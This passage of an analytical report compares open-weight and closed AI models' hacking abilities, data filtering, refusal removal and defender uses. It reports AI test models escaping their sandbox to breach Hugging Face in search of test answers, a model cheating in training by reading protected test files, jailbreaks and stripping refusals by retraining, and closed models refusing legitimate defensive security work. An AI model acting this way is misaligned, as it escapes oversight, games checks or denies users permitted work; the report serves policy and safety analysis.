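The result depends on which dates the tester uses. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company planned to publish the weights on 4 November. Counting to 4 November gives 148 days, or nearly five months. That date is the better end point for the preparation window, the time defenders have to fix their systems, because Moonshot could still monitor and block users until the weights were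 public.

The choice of closed model can make a larger difference. In principle the tester should use the first closed model that reached the level, and Mythos 5 may not have been the first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which Project Glasswing partners received on 7 April. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the gap until Kimi's weights were published was 211 days, about seven months. Finding an earlier closed model at the same level can only lengthen the gap, so four and a half months is best read as a minimum.

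The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. Kimi K3, launched 100 days after Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview, also completed it. If one completion is enough, the gap was a little over three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven, so requiring equal reliability would give a longer gap.

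Epoch AI compares more than one pair of models on its Cyber ECI, a single scale that combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development. On 16 October it estimated that GLM-5.3, then the highest-scoring open-weight model, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a week later, so Epoch's estimate and AISI's December figure cover different models as well as different skills, and they don't contradict each other. For AI ability in general, Epoch had put the average gap since January at four months, which suggests open models lag somewhat more in cyber skill than overall.

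Some disagreement is unavoidable because models have uneven skills. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI tested two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench, which involves attacks on web applications, by 50.5 to 42.2. Gpt-oss scored higher on the puzzles of Cybench, by 49.5 to 40.0. Kimi trailed the closed GPT-5 by 15 points on one test and by more than 33 on the other, so a tester could have honestly reported either a moderate gap or a huge one, depending on the test.

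A shorter gap in months also does not mean that the models have become more similar in ability. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of task leading models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same path as closed ones, only later, the ratio between the task lengths they can handle is 2 raised to the power of the gap divided by the doubling time.

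With the 2025 figures, a gap of six to ten months and a doubling time of eight months, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. With a gap of four to seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.8. This rough calculation suggests that the difference in ability stayed about the same, or even grew, while the gap in months shrank. Defenders have less time to prepare for models that are improving faster.

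### Do the tests underrate open models?

Tests may not show an open model's full ability. AISI says its July results probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker has good reason to make that effort, and can also retrain the weights for hacking. Token limits might also lower the results. In AISI's May tests, models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a model that thinks at length may run out of tokens before it reaches the limit of its ability.

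However, a larger budget would also help the closed models. AISI tested this on narrow tasks by running all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit for an attempt. The same closed models remained the closest matches to the open ones. There is no equivalent check for the ranges, where the open models did worst. The official figures may therefore overstate the gap, but AISI's check makes it unlikely that a small budget explains most of it.

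The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to the public, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while the public gets them with safeguards on. The non-profit SaferAI ran a separate test, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. A closed model may refuse to help a criminal who has no special access, so for that person the practical gap could be much smaller than four months, or there might be none.

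### Would the attacks work on a real network?

Absolute success rates on a range probably overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. AISI's ranges have no security staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. A real defender might disconnect the first infected machine within minutes. AISI also planted a path to the goal in both Doing Life ranges, so the model in effect had advance information that persistence could succeed. The simulated companies had no cloud services, although many real companies depend on them.

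AISI has addressed some of these criticisms with its newer ranges. The Last Ones was weakly defended, but on Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had to get around real-time antivirus, and sometimes did. Zero Energy has no planted attack path. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's paper on that range, describes a company network whose security design had been formally reviewed. The Astra models' success there is much stronger evidence about well-secured networks than any result on The Last Ones. However, Thesis9 notes that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching.

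The lack of active defenders matters less for the gap between open and closed models, because every model had the same advantage. It could still distort the measured gap if, for example, Kimi set off many more alarms than Mythos 5 on the way to the same step. A test with active defenders would reveal that difference, but AISI's scoring does not penalise alarms.

Kimi's failure on Zero Energy is reassuring only for organisations whose networks are built as carefully. Doing Life follows baseline security guidance, which many real organisations fail to meet. For those organisations, the lack of a defender monitoring the network may be realistic.

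### Will the gap widen or close?

Epoch estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skill, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, the gap would have widened to 11 to 14 months, and they would have reached Mythos Preview's level in spring 2027 at the earliest. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on cyber ranges in 2026, so open models made a similar jump on that skill at least.

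However, AISI did not test exploit development in December. Epoch found the clearest evidence of Mythos Preview's lead in that skill, and Kimi K3 failed completely at it in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore have caught up with Mythos 5 at moving through a network while remaining well behind at writing new exploits. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, which gives it a reason to accept such a gap. The Decoder suggests that exploit skill might also spread slowly because Anthropic's filters leave rivals few advanced hacking answers to train on.

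Past gaps are not enough to determine how long open models will take to match the Astra models. A tester can calculate a gap only after an open model has caught up, so AISI's figure of four and a half months is for catching up with the June frontier. No open-weight model in AISI's published results has yet broken into Zero Energy.

AISI and Martin both cite an NCSC forecast that open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier during 2027. A gap of four to seven months between open and closed models would support this. Counted from 1 December, when AISI published the Astra results, it would end between April and July 2027, and even a one-year gap would end within 2027. An open-weight release in the spring would leave organisations only a few months to prepare for an attacker who can find an unplanned route into a carefully secured network.

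## Can a developer remove hacking skill before releasing the weights?

A developer can make an open-weight model somewhat worse at hacking, but none has yet shown that it can remove the skill and keep the model excellent at programming. In a well-documented attempt in October 2026, Moonshot AI left security material out of the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported that the released model still wrote working exploits for about four in five of the flaws in the company's test. Researchers have had more success removing knowledge of biology and medicine, although mostly from small models.

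### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of general text. In mid-training, it learns from a smaller amount of selected material, such as scientific papers or good code. Post-training teaches it to behave as an assistant and carry out long tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task.

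As Moonshot increased this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to execute arbitrary code. Constantin also gives scores for Kimi K3 and for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

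| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks, but also with one of 42 or 63. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of the filtering is a difference of two tasks. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large in the same direction between a quarter and a third of the time.

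Even if the percentages are exactly right, the cuts had a modest effect. The model still gained 47.7 points over Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts. Allowing three attempts per task may hide part of the effect, because a less reliable model can still succeed on its second or third try.

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot check how hard the tasks are or how much the hints give away. The tasks are probably easier than those in ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The score of 81 per cent therefore does not mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into four out of five browsers. It's also unclear how Moonshot decided what counted as security-related, and a filter that missed a lot of security-related material would have had a small effect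 for that reason alone.

Independent testing by AISI confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. It performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges. But AISI tested only the released version, so its results cannot show how much better the unfiltered version would have been.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making a harmless model. Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to slightly below it. This approach is a reasonable way to limit marginal risk, but it permits more dangerous open models whenever closed models improve.

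The filtering does not seem to have badly damaged the model's programming ability. Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, measuring how much the filtering affected coding would require the unfiltered version's scores for comparison.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer shows a model harmful requests during post-training and rewards it for declining them. This changes when the model will help but leaves most of its abilities intact, and further training can undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such late training as a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. It reports that existing methods for making safeguards durable failed within several hundred steps of retraining.

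Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy until it refused almost no unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy did as well as the original on a general science test. An attacker who can do the same retraining would lose very little capability by removing the refusals.

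Many open models rarely refuse cybersecurity requests, so there are few refusals to remove. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests. A year later, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

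SaferAI's result is stronger evidence about Z.ai's choices than about what is technically possible. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse, a skilled group could have undone the training. Refusals would still have hindered people who rent GLM-5.2 from a host and have neither the knowledge nor the access to retrain it. That benefit matters because hardware costs push most users towards hosts.

Refusals hurt defenders, whose requests often look just like an attacker's. A model that refused as often as Opus 4.7 did would be almost useless to them. Closed models can also have weak refusals. The Next Web reports that testers at the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

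### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is meant to stop a model from ever learning the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested it by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

The filter searches each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest version drops every document with at least two of them, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version uses a small AI classifier to review flagged documents from the later stage of training and restore those about harmless biology. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

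The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this retraining, while safeguards added after the original training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

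The researchers also tested "circuit breaking", which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. It worked about as well as filtering until the model was trained further, then quickly lost its effect, even when the new training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance has limits. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can do that can probably retrain for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The datasets and tests they drew on, which cover several dangerous subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

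This obstacle is probably smaller for hacking. Wallace and colleagues assembled 264 practice challenges from public hacking competitions. A computer can also check within seconds whether an exploit works, while checking a claim about a virus may require a laboratory.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers, then gave the tested models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason, even without knowing the facts beforehand. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

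The paper suggests that this weakness often matters little in biology, since a person who can look up the passage hardly needs the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, because anyone can read a public description of a vulnerability, but turning it into an exploit takes skill and time, and the model does that work. Moonshot's test gives the model source code and a hint, so the weak effect of Moonshot's filtering is not surprising.

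Newer studies suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to harmless skills. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold, measured in computing. Even these models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

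Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear deficit in biology when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything relevant, because halving the data still leaves a model a great deal to learn from. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is uninformative without a before-and-after test.

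### Making the removal last

Some researchers filter the training text and also try to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, with regular steps in between that pushed the models to predict medical text less accurately. To restore normal performance in a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, though the trade-off improved in larger models.

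Another approach is to put the unwanted knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a small module for each sensitive subject and arranged the training so that each subject mainly changed its own module. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as training without the subject. The difference between models with and without the removed subject grew as the researchers increased the model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

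This would let a developer openly release the model without the cybersecurity module and keep the complete version for vetted users. It also takes much less training than making several filtered models. For five versions, it took about a fifth as much.

Roland and colleagues removed four subjects, including cybersecurity, which makes their study unusually relevant. However, their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text. A model could become bad at that and still find a missing length check in a program. They also tested whether the removal withstood retraining on only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability.

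These results are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of nine attacks, with results for 21 open-weight models. Until developers report results on a similar set, a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" mostly means that it withstood the attacks its developers thought to try.

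### Testing the worst case before release

Anyone who downloads the model can change it, so a test of the released version shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it. To estimate the maximum, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and several million dollars for computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

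The retrained model improved considerably in biology, partly because it stopped refusing requests, but only slightly on professional-level hacking competition puzzles, where the difference was within the margin of error. Its hacking performance remained below that of o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

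Repeated attempts were not a practical substitute for skill. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code on their own machine might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed tests of a retrained gpt-oss. They concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

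OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was much tougher than checking how often a model refuses. The method's main weakness was that the training material contained no real zero-days. The software around the model was also fairly simple, so a determined group might have gotten better results from it.

The reassuring finding that retraining adds little to gpt-oss depended on how limited models were in 2025. Most of the model's failures were unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising ideas too early, and training it on hacking puzzles did little to fix those habits. By late 2026, open models had become much better at long tasks in general, so the finding is almost no evidence of how much retraining would add to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

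Other developers have not always gone as far. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) accepts that a fuller test of its coding model's offensive skill would include malicious retraining, but leaves this to future reports. The most useful addition to Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro would be the released model's score after a serious attempt to restore what the filter removed. If a little retraining brought the score back to 90.5 per cent, the filter would protect only against people who use the model unmodified.

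Wallace and colleagues also see a problem with judging each release only against the last, because successive open models could each add a small marginal risk but together raise public capability to a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, which Moonshot's release principle does not include.

### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

One argument for treating hacking differently from biology is that harmful material is harder to identify in code than in biological data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes two biological models with fairly clear exclusions. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. A developer can look up which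 organism a sequence belongs to, but code has no label showing that it is useful only to attackers.

To write the library catalogue program from the earlier example safely, a model must understand what an overlong title does to neighbouring memory. An attacker starts from the same understanding. A filter strict enough to remove it would probably leave a model that mishandled long titles more often and could not recognise the patch.

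O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. They found that filtering worked for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got much weaker protection, apparently because a model can behave badly without knowing any particular fact. Hacking requires some precise facts, such as how a particular browser manages memory, but it also requires reading code, using tools and persisting after failure, which a model learns from nearly all its programming data.

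Most of the evidence from actual hacking tests supports this. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent even though Moonshot had removed the security data from its additional training. Unless the filter missed a great deal, general coding and long-task training must have produced most of that gain. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly concludes that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models more in working reliably through long operations than in basic security knowledge. OpenAI's list of gpt-oss's failures supports the same conclusion.

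There is also evidence that a model can gain general skills without gaining hacking skills. In 2025, *Cyber-Zero* reported that training models on ordinary code did not transfer to security tasks, although it tested much weaker models. Kimi K3 is a more recent example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links its poor exploit-writing to American allegations that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If Anthropic's filters had kept hacking answers out of those outputs, Kimi K3 would have learned general skills without the exploit skills. This is only an allegation, and the later jump to 81 per cent suggests that the gap may not last long if general training continues.

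The contrast with biology is also easy to exaggerate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causes, so keywords and crude removal can't separate them. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the strict filter for biology also discards articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The successful studies mostly avoided the hardest distinctions by removing a broad subject, such as medicine, or by using an existing list of questions to define what was dangerous. They also tested only knowledge, usually through written questions or text prediction, and never asked a model to carry out laboratory work.

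So part of the difference between the biology results and Moonshot's comes from the tests. Removing security knowledge might look as successful as removing biological knowledge if researchers tested both with multiple-choice questions. Removing biological knowledge might look less successful if they tested whether a model with access to research papers could guide an experiment.

A fair comparison would require training two large models from scratch, one with security material and one without, and testing each on hacking and ordinary programming. Moonshot's experiment comes fairly close, but it started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. It shows that late filtering has a small effect on a model that can already hack, but it doesn't show how much a developer could achieve by filtering from the beginning.

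## What do defenders and other users gain from an open release?

An open release most helps defenders who lack approval to use the strongest closed models or cannot send their data to another company. Hugging Face lacked that approval during a breach in July 2026, and filters on the closed models it could use blocked much of its investigation. Researchers have also shown that open models can find real flaws cheaply. There is much less evidence that this makes the software people use safer, since somebody still has to write and install each patch.

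### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied their software packages, got online on 8 July, and looked for the answers to the test. They targeted Hugging Face because it might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

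Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected an intruder the company could not yet identify, and its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

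Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from Hugging Face's later technical account that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", which implies they did some of it. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

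Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis, although Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writes that the company used the model both to detect the breach and to respond to it. Hugging Face gives no measure of how accurate the analysis was. Its business is hosting open models, so it also has a commercial reason to praise them.

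The attacker was a pair of closed models. Hugging Face complained that the intruder "was bound by no usage policy", and it turned out that OpenAI had removed the safeguards for its test. The incident is therefore an example of an open model helping a defender, but we can't infer from it how often open models help attackers.

### Defenders outside the approved lists

A filter cannot reliably distinguish an investigator from an intruder by the text of a request, so a vendor that wants to stop intruders must either block some investigators or check who is asking. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argues that lists of approved users cannot solve this, because nobody can predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face was outside Project Glasswing and had only Fable 5. On this view, defenders need a capable tool that they can use without anyone's approval.

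Other people have had the same trouble in calmer conditions. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that wanted a security review of its own open-source project. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would not complete it. One stopped early and the other tried to hand over to a weaker model, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead. Filters can also let attackers through. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who claimed to be doing authorised testing and triggered only ten policy flags in over 1,000 sessions with two closed models.

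Providers could instead approve more defenders for vetted access, and do it faster. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme after the breach. If Hugging Face had been approved earlier, it might have had a stronger model than GLM-5.2, and OpenAI could still have watched for misuse. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Yadav replies that access granted after a breach helps Hugging Face but not the next victim.

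That reply works well if only a short list of invited organisations can use a closed model, but less well if any organisation can join the access programme before it has an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but defenders could also prepare by getting approval to use a closed model. Open models would still matter to defenders whom vendors reject or never vet.

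Sherman adds that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that refused. This is slightly overstated, since American open-weight models such as gpt-oss were also available. But CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, so a ban would still have forced the company to use a less capable model.

### Keeping secret code and live evidence in-house

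Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused. Running it privately also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, on the company's own systems during the analysis. Banks, governments and operators of critical infrastructure have a similar concern about source code, and often refuse to let a security reviewer send it to a cloud service, whatever the contract terms.

In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl tested whether a model running locally could produce a useful review. He ran Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, on a Mac laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and compared it with two larger models in the cloud. The models reviewed a finance application and a voting application, and Qwen finished each in under 90 minutes without human prompting along the way.

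| Possible flaws reported | Claude Opus 4.6, cloud | GLM-5, cloud | Qwen3.6, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance application | 43 | 49 | 49 |
| Voting application | 26 | 19 | 34 |

These are counts of reports, and Nohl warns that not all of them are confirmed flaws, so a model could rank first by raising more false alarms. The models were also given different instructions, with Qwen's review broken into small steps. The experiment does show that a model running on a laptop can contribute to a professional review, which is a big change from needing a server with 750 gigabytes of memory.

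The review was not completely private either, because a Claude model in the cloud planned the steps and merged the results. The model never received the source code, but it did receive file names, database structure and lists of components, which can reveal a good deal about a system. Even Fable 5 did this planning without refusing, so its filters do not block all defensive work. GLM-5 could in principle do the whole job offline, but its report cited output files from scanning tools that did not exist.

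A model from an untrusted developer might also contain a backdoor, as Sherman acknowledges. Running it on a disconnected machine stops it from sending data out, but would not reveal that someone had trained it to overlook a particular kind of flaw. Using a second model from another developer is a partial check. Nohl's four models found 53 categories of flaw between them, but only two were found by all four. The fourth model reviewed only one of the applications, which lowers the overlap, but the models clearly missed different flaws.

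### A tool that nobody can switch off

A security team that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June, and the version that returned blocked harmless coding requests more often. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.2 did not have to worry about either change.

Most users rent the model from a host, however, and a host can withdraw it. They are still better off than the customers of a closed model, because another host can load the same files. If a government ordered every host within its borders to stop, only those with their own hardware would be safe. (Foreign governments have an obvious interest in this kind of independence.)

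The more serious objection is that attackers get the same guarantee. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, for the same reason that the benefit is dependable. A developer cannot revoke attackers' access to published weights while preserving access for defenders. The guarantee also covers only the downloaded version. A defender who relies on it may be facing newer models a year later, and Z.ai is not obliged to publish its next one.

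### Testing by outsiders

Anyone with the hardware can test an open model without asking permission, publish unflattering results and let others repeat the work. The security company Semgrep published a test of GLM-5.2 six days after the weights appeared, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after they appeared, on 8 July. Some safety research needs the weights because researchers examine or change what happens inside the model, as a team at AISI does. Access through a developer's service can be a poor substitute, as AISI and CAISI found with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

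Outsiders can also study closed models if the developer lets them. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and government institutes have tested closed models with the safeguards off. When a model is inspected before release, the developer can still act on the result. If CAISI had found something alarming in GLM-5.2 on 8 July, nobody could have recalled the model, because its weights were already public.

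Open weights matter most to researchers whom developers would not invite to study their models, and for work on a model's internals. Even with the weights, an outsider who finds a strange behaviour may be unable to trace its cause without the training data. For example, Semgrep learned from Z.ai's release notes that GLM-5.2 had tried to cheat during training by reading protected test files.

### Spreading control of a general technology

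If AI becomes important in most kinds of work, the few companies that control the best models could gain great economic and political power. They could raise prices, favour some customers or shut others out. Published weights limit this power because anyone with suitable machines can offer the same model. On the economic argument, Yadav cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who says that open models put AI within reach of more firms, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who warns against value staying with the few companies that build the models.

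Huang sells the chips on which people would run those models, so he has a financial interest in their release. There is also little direct evidence. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so they relied on evidence from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. That estimate covers software that people can rebuild and improve themselves, which they usually cannot do with an open-weight model.

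Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it much more than the ability to build one, so a world that relied on free models from Z.ai and Moonshot would depend on those two companies' decisions. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that a published model still gives its users bargaining power, even if the developer doesn't release the weights of its next one.

The argument that open release spreads power has little to do with hacking. A small business that wants a cheap writing assistant, or freedom from a dominant supplier, gains nothing from a model's ability to exploit a browser. If developers could remove that ability without damaging the model's other abilities, a filtered release would spread power just as well. The argument supports releasing cyber-capable models only because nobody has yet shown how to separate a model's hacking ability from its programming ability.

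### What have defenders found with open models?

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tests how well models find one common type of flaw. Suppose a library's website shows a reader's loans at an address that ends in their card number. If the site never checks who is logged in, any reader can change the number and see someone else's loans. Semgrep asked models to find missing checks of this kind in real open-source applications where it already knew the answers.

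It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws it finds. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent. Anthropic's coding tool scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with newer Opus models, while the other open models scored between 17 and 23 per cent. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each real flaw it found.

A score of 39 per cent is still low. A model would get it if, for instance, 39 per cent of its reports were real and it found 39 per cent of the flaws. Semgrep ran the test once, so a two-point lead means very little. Semgrep's own product, which lists the places where such a flaw could occur and points a closed model at them, scored 53 and 61 per cent. The company has an interest in that result, but it fits with other work suggesting that the software around the model matters a lot. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus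 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* put the newer model's cost at about a seventh of Opus 4.8's. There was some unexplained variation between runs, and the model still trailed the best closed models.

Open models have also found flaws that nobody had reported. Provos (2026), in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, built a system in which one copy of a model directs others and keeps a journal of what they have tried. Using GLM 5.1, the system found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years and produced code that triggered it. Investigating a moderately sized program cost about $30 with either GLM 5.1 or Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet, compared with $150 with Opus.

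Provos still needed a closed model, Opus 4.7, to establish how serious the flaw was, and he used it until it refused to continue building an exploit. He ran GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers because the smaller model he tried locally could not do the task. The work was therefore a success for cheap, widely available models, but only partly for privately run ones.

Z.ai reports much larger numbers, with 2,436 vulnerabilities listed in its public ledger, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai rates more than 1,000 of them as high or critical, and that some are in the Linux kernel. Even if every entry is correct, the ledger shows what a developer with plenty of computing power can find with its own models, and an ordinary security team may find far fewer.

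### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maintainers write a patch and users install it. Suppose a volunteer project receives 50 valid reports a week and can deal with ten. After ten weeks it has 400 unfixed flaws, and an attacker with the same model may find many of them. Z.ai offers maintainers free scans, but these would add to the project's backlog when it needs more people to write fixes.

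False alarms add to the maintainer's queue. Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* summarises an experiment in which researchers showed eight models a function with a known flaw, and all eight spotted it. The researchers then fixed the flaw and showed each model the safe version three times. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised it as safe every time. Two other models did so once or twice, and the remaining five never did, so their warnings would not help a maintainer tell the flawed version from the fixed one.

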